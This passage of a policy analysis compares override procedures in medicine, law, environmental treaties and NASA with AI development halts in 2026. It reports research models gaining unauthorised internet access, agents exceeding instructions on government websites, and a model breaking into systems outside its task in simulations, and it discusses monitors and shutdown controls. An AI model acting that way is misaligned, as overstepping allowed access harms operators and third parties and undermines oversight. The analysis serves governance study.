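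Congress had never voted to authorise the war, but Republicans still suffered heavy losses in the midterm elections on 3 November. Voters named the war and its effect on the economy among their main concerns, CBS News reports. A month or two earlier, a poll had found that only 26% of Americans approved of the administration's handling of the war. Voters had other complaints too, so it's unclear how much the war contributed to the losses. But the election suggests that legislators who avoid a renewal vote may still be blamed for what continues without one, at least when the harm is visible and their party leads the government. An AI override that raised risks without causing an accident would probably attract much less attention.

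### Permissions without an end date

Presidents have less need to reinterpret the 60-day limit when they can point to an old authorisation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible and set no expiry date. In 2014 the Obama administration first reported its strikes on the Islamic State as separate incidents, then argued that the 2001 authorisation covered the campaign, although Congress had passed it with a different enemy in mind. The Los Angeles Times cites data showing that Obama ordered 542 drone strikes in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia without renewed approval from Congress.

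A separate authorisation for war in Iraq, passed in 2002, had a similar history. The first Trump administration cited it in 2020 to justify killing an Iranian commander, Qassem Soleimani, and Congress repealed it only in late 2025, long after the Iraq war. Officials in that administration had also suggested that the 2001 authorisation might cover a war with Iran, because some al-Qaeda members had dealt with the country, but they persuaded few people.

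Both authorisations worked like overrides that stay in force until someone revokes them. With a sunset, presidents would have had to ask Congress again when the enemy changed. If an AI council lifted a halt for "defensive research" with no end date, a later government could use the same permission for a very different project. The council could limit this by setting an end date and naming the specific run or developer in the permission.

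Funding expires, which may give opponents of the Iran war a better way to restrain it. *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) points out that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 but won't have the votes to override a veto. An extra funding bill for the war would need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could block it. Just Security notes that 47 senators voted to end the fighting in one of the spring votes. That was 20 short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, but six more than opponents would need to block the funding.

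Refusing to fund a war has drawbacks as a way to stop it. The government might be able to keep fighting for some time on existing funds, and members of Congress who block a bill risk blame for leaving troops short of supplies. If the war money is part of a general funding bill, blocking it may also shut down much of the government. In November the Democratic senator Tim Kaine said his party was considering limits on the war as part of talks over a stopgap funding law, which Congress had to pass by 11 December.

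An AI treaty could use computing power in the same way, through the licensed chips that Scher and colleagues describe. A developer that wanted to continue after an override expired would need enough votes for a new licence, however it defined its training run.

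## Trials and records of reason-giving requirements

In the formal models, a reason-giving requirement works only if someone can test the reason. Doctors, judges, governments and engineers have worked under such requirements, with very different results.

### Drug alerts that doctors can override

Hospital ordering systems warn clinicians when a drug they order could be dangerous. Clinicians can usually override the warning, often by ticking a box or typing a reason. The epidemiologist Brian Strom and his team tested a warning that took much more effort to override, in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007. The warning was about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause serious bleeding.

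The team assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. According to HCPLive, a medical news site, clinicians in the first group had to phone the pharmacy to continue with the order, while those in the control group saw a pop-up that was easy to override. Penn Medicine reports that the clinicians wrote about 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, of which 342 set off an alert. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the first group, 111 of the 194 alerts succeeded (57%), compared with 20 of the 148 in the control group (14%). Clinicians therefore overrode 43% of the alerts in the first group and 86% of those in the control group.

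A review board stopped the trial after six months because the hard alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None came to harm. Clinicians who got the hard alert dropped 111 orders, but would have dropped only about 26 if they had responded as the control group did, so the alert prevented roughly 21 risky combinations for each patient whose treatment it delayed. Many of those combinations would never have caused bleeding, so this ratio does not show that the alert was worthwhile. An AI halt that was equally hard to override would probably also delay some justified work, such as an urgent training run to repair a faulty safeguard.

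The phone call was inconvenient and brought in a second person, so it is unclear which of the two discouraged overrides. Another trial by the same team helps a little. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a warning about combining warfarin with certain painkillers, which required clinicians to respond on screen. It worked no better than a passive warning, and in both groups clinicians dropped the order after only about a quarter of alerts. Having to respond on screen had no visible effect, while having to phone a colleague had a large one, although the two trials involved different drugs.

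A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of ordinary alerts. The alerts are part of the problem, since clinicians are especially likely to ignore warnings they consider unimportant, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a PSNet summary from the US health agency AHRQ. Whether ordinary alerts help patients is uncertain. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, mostly of low quality. Only 13 were randomised, and only two of those concealed which group the next participant would join.

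### Kentucky's bail judges

Since 1976, Kentucky has used a formula to score the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could still require money bail but had to give a reason, according to the economist Alex Albright's slides for *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*.

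Research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, summarised in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, found that the median judge followed the default, release without money bail, for only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, which implies an override rate of about two thirds. The share of these defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if every judge had always followed the default.

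In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson found that even this small effect faded as judges gradually returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Judges had to give a reason for an override, but overrides still became normal. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

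Judges were also more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores, according to Albright's 2019 research. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read a moderate score as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Part of the overall racial gap instead arose because judges in counties with more white residents followed the new default more often. A reviewer who read one judge's reasons at a time might find each plausible and miss the pattern. A reviewer would similarly need to compare decisions across cases to notice if an AI council lifted halts more readily for developers from powerful states.

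In later work, Albright considered two theories of why a recommendation changes judges' decisions. One is that it limits the damage to a judge's reputation if a released defendant commits a crime, because the judge can point to having followed it. This theory predicts more lenient decisions for defendants just inside the range that the recommendation covered, and Albright found this pattern. The other theory is that the formula tells judges something about the defendant. But judges already had the scores before 2011, so under that theory the new recommendation should have had no effect.

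Albright's result is consistent with the small rise in releases, because a recommendation can shift decisions in borderline cases while judges depart from it in many others. Judges also had an incentive to err toward detention, since a crime committed by a released defendant is visible but nobody can observe that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who departed from the default to require money bail therefore risked little by giving a weak reason.

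Kentucky also ran a programme that released some low-level arrestees automatically, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut their total hours in detention by 43%, raised the rate of missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, and had no clear effect on new arrests. The 2011 law covered other defendants, so the figures for the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a default can lose much of its effect when judges are free to depart from it.

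### Yearly exemptions for methyl bromide

Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, developed countries were supposed to stop producing and consuming the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005. A country that wants to continue can ask for a critical-use exemption, but it has to name the crop or other use and the amount, and show that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative.

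A committee of technical experts evaluates each request and publishes its findings in time for governments to read them before deciding. It issued an interim evaluation in May 2024, UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024), and a final one in August. The treaty's member countries then decided at their annual meeting. They may disregard the experts, but in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* they agreed that all of them should strive to respect the results of the committee's work.

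Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that the countries had agreed to exempt more than 12,500 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005 and then added more. For 2006 they approved over 11,700 tonnes, plus 3,000 provisionally. In 2005 the US environmental regulator moved to authorise a further 611 tonnes, all of which had to come from stocks produced or imported before that year (EPA, 2005).

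Twenty years later, the exemptions had almost disappeared. The countries approved only one for 2025, according to the decision reproduced by InforMEA. It let Canada use up to 2.85 tonnes on strawberry runners, the young plants that growers sell to fruit farms. That is about 0.02% of the amount first agreed for 2005. Canada had to subtract any stocks it already held and report on its use, and it filed its accounts, according to a 2026 compliance paper from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

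Here repeated exemptions did not lead to normalisation. The procedure probably helped, because each year a government had to defend a particular amount to experts who knew what growers elsewhere were using. But growers also developed alternatives, which gave governments fewer grounds to request exemptions, and it is unclear from the record how much each factor contributed. The fall in these exemptions is also a poor measure of total use, because the treaty exempts fumigation for quarantine and before shipment without this yearly review, and those uses account for much of the methyl bromide that countries still use.

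An AI treaty could copy the methyl bromide procedure by requiring a developer to apply for an exemption for a named training run of a stated size and to prove each year that it still needed the exemption. The comparison is weaker on timing, because a strawberry grower can wait several months for a decision more easily than a company racing a rival. It is also weaker because better alternatives reduced demand for methyl bromide, while demand for larger training runs may keep growing.

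### The committee that can exempt a project from species law

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 originally had no override. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam, which was more than 80% complete, because it would have wiped out the snail darter, a small fish. According to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption*, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee less than five months later. The committee can let a federal project go ahead even if a species may die out as a result, hence its nickname, the "God Squad".

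The ordinary route to an exemption is demanding. Earthjustice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit on behalf of four conservation groups, sets out the steps:

1. Government biologists conclude that the project would jeopardise a species or destroy its critical habitat.
2. The applicant explains in writing why it cannot change the project.
3. The Secretary of the Interior checks that the applicant made a genuine effort to find alternatives and has not already committed resources irreversibly.
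4. An administrative law judge holds a hearing, and the Secretary writes a report on the evidence.
5. At least five of the committee's seven members must find that no reasonable alternative exists, that the benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, and that the project matters regionally or nationally.

The committee must also require measures to reduce the harm. Six of its members are senior federal officials, and the president appoints the seventh from the affected state.

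Few applicants have won an exemption through this procedure. *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (KIOS, 2026) reports that before 2026 the committee had met only three times and only one exemption had taken effect. *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that in 1992 the committee allowed some timber sales that threatened the northern spotted owl, but the government withdrew those exemptions after environmental groups sued. Congress had created the committee for the Tellico Dam, but the committee refused to exempt it. Later in 1979 Congress exempted the dam through a spending law, bypassing the demanding procedure that had restrained the committee.

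The act also allows an exemption on much less evidence. The committee "shall" grant one if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Nobody used this provision for almost 48 years. In January 2025 President Trump declared an energy emergency and ordered the committee to meet at least four times a year. On 13 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth found that all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico needed an exemption, and the committee approved it on 31 March. According to Earthjustice, the meeting lasted less than 17 minutes, and the public could read Hegseth's finding only after the vote.

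Hegseth's main reason was that lawsuits by environmental groups might one day stop drilling. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* points out that he acknowledged drilling did not face a halt at the time. He cited one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit as evidence that legal uncertainty was disrupting companies' plans. Government biologists had concluded in 2025 that drilling could continue without jeopardising the Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain, if the industry helped to develop ways of detecting whales near its ships. Under the ordinary route, this alternative would have counted against an exemption.

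All six officials present voted for the exemption. Reuters' *Gulf Drillers Win Exemption From Species Law* (2026) reports that they said Hegseth's request obliged them to. One of them was Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, who as an academic had co-written the costly verification model in which someone checks a claim before granting an escape. The committee held that the usual application, standards and mitigation measures did not apply. However, the law firm Bracewell (2026) explains that operators must still follow measures already built into the drilling programme, such as ship speed limits, but not the additional whale detection requirement.

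On 25 June 2026 a federal court threw out a separate challenge to the government's species analyses for Gulf drilling because the exemption had superseded them, according to Holland & Knight (2026). dpa-AFX's *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reports that in November another court dismissed all three lawsuits against the exemption itself within eight days. The court held that only an appeals court could hear them.

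The law provides for judicial review, but no court has yet ruled on whether Hegseth's reasons were good enough. Environmental groups withdrew their petitions from the appeals court. The remaining case there, brought by oil and gas interests, concerns whether the committee may attach protective measures to an exemption. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) gives 6 January 2027 as the date for oral argument and notes that the environmental groups can still appeal the November dismissals.

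### The launch constraint before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped from one of the two booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had repeatedly found damaged O-rings in boosters recovered from earlier flights.

At NASA, a launch constraint prevented launches over a serious safety problem unless an official waived it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed one in July 1985 after engineers found that gas had burned through the main O-ring of a nozzle joint. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident reported in 1986 that Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. The senior officials who approved launches did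 not know about the constraint or the waivers. The joint that failed on Challenger was in a different part of the booster but also relied on O-rings.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and rejected the view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Waivers were a legitimate procedure that required a technical justification, and engineers supplied one. In her account, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Safe flights then seemed to confirm their judgement.

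Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each justification widened the range of damage that engineers considered acceptable, and the next one started from there. Requiring written reasons did not stop this, because engineers used earlier reasons as part of the evidence for later ones. An AI council could follow the same path if it lifted a halt and then cited the months without an accident as proof that the next model was safe. Such a period is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence if accidents are rare or the next model is much more capable.

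The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the data, and Morton Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation after a private discussion. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the commission that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. In practice, the default had moved from stopping to flying, although the official procedure had not changed.

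### What made a reason matter

The table sets out who tested the reason in each case before the override took effect.

| Procedure | Outside test of the reason | What the person seeking the override had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drug alert | Pharmacy, by phone | Stop and make the call | 43% of alerts overridden |
| Drug alert needing a response | None | Respond on screen | About three quarters overridden |
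| Kentucky bail default | None | Give a reason | Median judge departed from it about two thirds of the time |
| Methyl bromide exemption | Technical committee, then other governments | Apply each year with evidence | Over 12,500 tonnes for 2005, 2.85 for 2025 |
| Species exemption, ordinary route | Hearing, report and five of seven votes | Show that no reasonable alternative exists | One exemption took effect before 2026 |
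| Species exemption, security route | None that could refuse, on the committee's reading | Obtain the Secretary of Defense's finding | Granted on the only request |
| Shuttle launch constraint | None outside the booster project | Justify the waiver technically | Six waivers in a row |

An outside reviewer with the power to refuse makes the clearest difference. The best comparison is between the two routes to a species exemption, because the same committee decides both under the same law. The committee rarely granted an exemption that lasted when it had to test the evidence itself, but it agreed in minutes when it considered itself bound by someone else's finding. The comparison is imperfect because the members in 2026 served a president who wanted more drilling, and they might have approved the exemption under the ordinary route as well.

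The reviewer also needs evidence about the particular case. A request for methyl bromide is for a specific crop and amount, so experts can check whether other growers manage without it. Hegseth's finding covered every oil and gas activity in the Gulf and rested on what courts might do later, which nobody could check in March 2026. If an AI developer claimed that a faulty test had triggered a halt, evaluators could check by repeating the test. A claim that the halt endangered national security would be much harder to check, especially if the supporting evidence were secret.

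Publication seems to help mainly when it comes early enough for someone to act on it. Other governments could read the experts' views on methyl bromide before voting. Hegseth's finding became public after the committee had voted, and the waivers on the shuttle boosters never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. None of these cases isolates the effect of publication, so it may have an effect that they do not show.

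The effort of requesting an override can deter people even if no one judges their reasons. A busy clinician may drop an order to avoid phoning the pharmacist, even if the pharmacist would have agreed at once. The hard alert probably worked partly through this deterrent, which would also explain why it delayed treatment for patients who needed both drugs. Faster review would weaken the deterrent but also delay fewer justified overrides.

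Even a good reviewer, such as a pharmacist or an expert panel, might begin to approve requests by habit after a year of granting similar ones, much as the shuttle engineers did. Germany's constitutional court guards against this by requiring parliament to explain itself more fully each time it declares another emergency. At NASA, by contrast, each accepted justification made the next one easier to write.

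### Whose name is on the reason

A signed reason makes it easy to find the person responsible after an accident. The Challenger commission could name Mulloy because he had both imposed and waived the constraint. Being identifiable did not stop him from waiving it, since he presumably believed the justifications and did not expect an accident. The prospect of blame deters officials only if they think the override might go wrong and that people will trace it to them.

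People who expect trouble may refuse to sign. When Morton Thiokol reversed its advice against launching Challenger, NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it. Joseph Kilminster, a vice president in Utah, signed instead, and the launch went ahead. McDonald's refusal might have stopped the launch if the procedure had specifically required his signature. If an AI treaty accepted any senior official's signature, the council could keep asking until somebody agreed. Requiring the chief evaluator's signature would prevent this by giving that person a veto.

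A signature can also let everyone else involved shift the blame to the signer. NASA's managers could point to the company's signed recommendation, although they had argued against its earlier advice. The six officials who exempted Gulf drilling could point to Hegseth, whose finding they said left them no choice. Hegseth was responsible for the finding, but he could say he was protecting the armed forces, and he had no vote on the exemption. If an oil spill killed the last Rice's whales, Hegseth and the officials could each name someone else who had made the exemption possible.

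If the public accepts that the committee members had no choice, they might escape blame, like the delegates in Oexl's experiment who could only start a random draw. Conservation groups dispute that the members had no choice, arguing in court that the committee still had to follow the ordinary procedure and make its own decision.

Vague reasons also protect the official who signs them. A claim that a particular test gave a false reading can turn out to be wrong within days, but a claim that a halt might weaken the country in future will probably never be clearly proved or disproved. If an AI treaty required only a signed statement, cautious officials would have good cause to give the broader reason, even when they also had a specific one that evaluators could check.

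## How AI halts were ended or rewritten in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, and a US government order interrupted access to two models made by Anthropic. Training or access resumed each time. People decided on these halts case by case, so none of them tested an automatic rule, but they are the nearest thing to a record of how companies and governments lift an AI halt.

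### OpenAI's summer pause

The first halt followed the July breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI described the halt in *Path to Astra* and an earlier post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well.

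OpenAI lifted the halt in stages, examining each research workload separately and giving priority to work on safety and alignment. On 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting for more secure systems. A council that can only keep or lift a whole halt could not proceed this way, so a treaty might let it release named runs one at a time.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported three days later that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it, although OpenAI was still evaluating the model. Axios thought this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.

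The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI said on 18 August that it first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training and tests, but it set no required score or deadline and appointed no outside reviewer. It restarted the run on 28 August and announced the restart four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), explaining that new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

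The evidence in that post supports releasing Astra better than it supports restarting the large run. When testers tried to get prohibited help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into systems outside its task in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the large run was meant to train future versions of Astra, which could behave differently after further training.

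When OpenAI resumed work, it expanded its monitoring, which used resources it could have spent on research. The company estimated that this monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This computing requirement grows with the amount of work OpenAI resumes, unlike the fixed penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's trade model. A treaty could similarly make continuous monitoring a condition of an override, which would directly reduce the risk in a way that a fine paid to other governments would not.

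### The September pause

OpenAI stopped its most capable models again after a research model gained unauthorised internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 dates the incident to 20 September in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which matches a restart on 1 October.

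Arab News, however, reported at the time that OpenAI decided to stop training on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. That would make the pause six days long. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI stopped training on 20 September and told the public five days later.

OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Nobody outside the company could tell when OpenAI had met that condition, because it depended on the company's own confidence. A condition that outsiders could check might require a named evaluator to repeat the security tests and find no unfixed weaknesses.

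Three days before OpenAI resumed training, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would make it a rule.

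Before restarting frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test the security of its research systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. It also improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. It announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the event, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The results came out three weeks after training had resumed. They gave the public some independent information about OpenAI's security but did not confirm that the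 company had been ready to restart.

A treaty could require reviewers to confirm repairs before a halt ends. The reviewers would share the blame if a later accident exposed a weakness they had missed, which could make them slow to approve repairs. Drafters would have to give the reviewers a deadline and decide whether the halt continues if it passes without a decision.

### The export-control order

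The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The researcher Muhammad Amir writes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an opinion article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that the US Commerce Department's order forced the suspension and that Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Export controls usually restrict what foreign customers may receive, so the order had a much wider effect than its legal basis suggests.

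According to Amir, Anthropic also said that the weakness behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. If so, halting only Anthropic's models removed little of the risk. That is as much a reason to extend the halt to the rivals as to lift it, though a company under a halt will prefer to have it lifted. Evaluators could at least check the factual claim by testing the other models for the same weakness.

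Neither article explains why the government lifted the restrictions. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, or officials may have accepted its point about rivals or responded to customer complaints. A published reason would have helped distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for safety. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

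### Who ended the halts, and on what evidence

The table lists OpenAI's hold on its largest run separately because the hold had its own condition and ended later than the two-week pause.

| | OpenAI's two-week pause | OpenAI's largest run | OpenAI's September pause | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What started it | Hugging Face breach | The breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Unauthorised internet access by a research model | A weakness in Anthropic's models |
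| Who could end it | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | US government |
| Condition stated beforehand | None found | More evidence of alignment | Confidence in additional safeguards | None found |
| Length | Two weeks | Until 28 August | 11 days | 18 days, with access back a day later |
| Published reason for ending it | Stronger isolation and monitoring | New safety and security requirements in place | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | None found |
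| Who checked the reason | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes | No reviewer named |

In each case, whoever imposed the halt could also end it. This makes it easier to stop, since a company risks less by pausing if it knows it can resume when it chooses. OpenAI might have hesitated to stop on 20 September if restarting had required ten votes on an international council. An automatic trigger avoids that hesitation, but if the override clause is demanding, developers could still try to keep the trigger from firing.

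### A company rule that requires a halt

OpenAI's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains a rule closer to an automatic halt. It defines High and Critical capability levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the policy requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

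For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

The halt is therefore triggered by a fact about the model, but it ends when OpenAI writes a standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The people who write the standard work for the company that wants to resume, and even a weak standard would end the halt.

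Another difficulty is that OpenAI never publicly classified a model as Critical while it still lacked safeguards it considered adequate. It suspected on 7 August that Astra might be Critical but made the formal finding only on 1 September, after it had restarted the large run for Astra's successors. In the post announcing the finding, OpenAI also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

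OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down 25 days before it was sure, because waiting for certainty would have been riskier. But under the same rule, a less careful developer could keep training the suspected model and delay the formal finding until its safeguards were ready, so the halt would never begin. A stricter rule could stop training once evaluators had good reason to suspect a Critical capability, and keep it stopped until they had ruled that out or approved the safeguards, though this would also stop more models that turn out to be harmless.

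OpenAI has made pausing the default when its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The process is not fully automatic, because staff still have to act. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

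OpenAI's plans for Astra came even closer to an automatic halt with an override. A monitor would pause a task if it detected possible unauthorised behaviour. ChatGPT users might then be asked to review the action before continuing, while tasks run through the company's API would stop. The ChatGPT version resembles the hospital drug alerts that clinicians could dismiss on screen. With enough pauses, OpenAI could measure how often users continue and whether they do so more quickly over time. That would be better evidence of how people dismiss warnings than of how governments lift a halt on training.

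### Overriding a halt and rewriting its rule

An override lets one case through and leaves the rule in place, while rewriting the rule changes every later case. Suppose a company must stop work on any model that scores 80 or more on a test of dangerous abilities, and its next four models score 82, 85, 88 and 91. If it overrides the halt for the first model only, one model goes ahead and the override rate is 25%. If it raises the threshold to 90 instead, the override rate is zero even though three models go ahead.

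In 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework while the halt was partly in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising it. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying a Critical threshold for cybersecurity worded almost the same as in the 2025 version.

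The changes OpenAI announced that summer made its practice stricter by requiring monitoring for more kinds of work and stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, continued this approach, and IT之家 reports that the company accepted slower releases as a result. A ban on rewriting rules during a halt would have delayed these improvements too.

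A treaty or company policy could instead let stricter rules apply at once but make any change that would end a current halt sooner wait until that halt was over. The Twenty-seventh Amendment similarly delays changes to congressional pay. A developer could still loosen the rule for its next model, but not to escape a halt it was already under.

Rewriting a halt rule also makes blame harder to assign. An override concerns a particular model on a particular date, so after an accident people can ask who approved it. In the example, someone harmed by the model that scored 88 would have to trace the harm to a threshold the company changed before that model existed. The managers who changed it might have left, and they could say they never made a decision about that model.

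### Blame and repeated use

Weaver's theory suggests that officials prefer halts they can attribute to someone else. In June, Anthropic could tell customers that the government had stopped their access. OpenAI announced its own pauses and took responsibility for them. Lawmakers and technical experts were urging developers to slow down at the time, so a pause could earn OpenAI approval as well as complaints.

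A company gets less credit for restarting than for pausing, and risks more blame. OpenAI announced the September pause about five days after it apparently began, but waited 22 days to announce the restart. That delay is consistent with avoiding blame, but it may also have been a security precaution. OpenAI's tests had found a flaw in software that many other companies use, and publishing the details before its makers released a fix could have helped attackers. OpenAI had also taken only four days to announce the earlier restart of its largest run.

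The evidence on repeated use is just as thin. OpenAI paused twice in three months and said it expected to do so again. The September incident came 23 days after the large run restarted in August, but the reports do not connect it to the restart, so it does not show that restarting was a mistake. Frequent pauses could mean that the company had become quicker to stop, or that stopping briefly and then resuming had become routine, as waivers did before the Challenger accident. Two pauses are too few to tell which.

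The three halts of known length all ended within three weeks. If only half of all AI halts ended that quickly, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three did. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but two of them involved the same company in the same few months. A developer may also have stopped and restarted a run without telling anyone, and such cases would be missing from any count.
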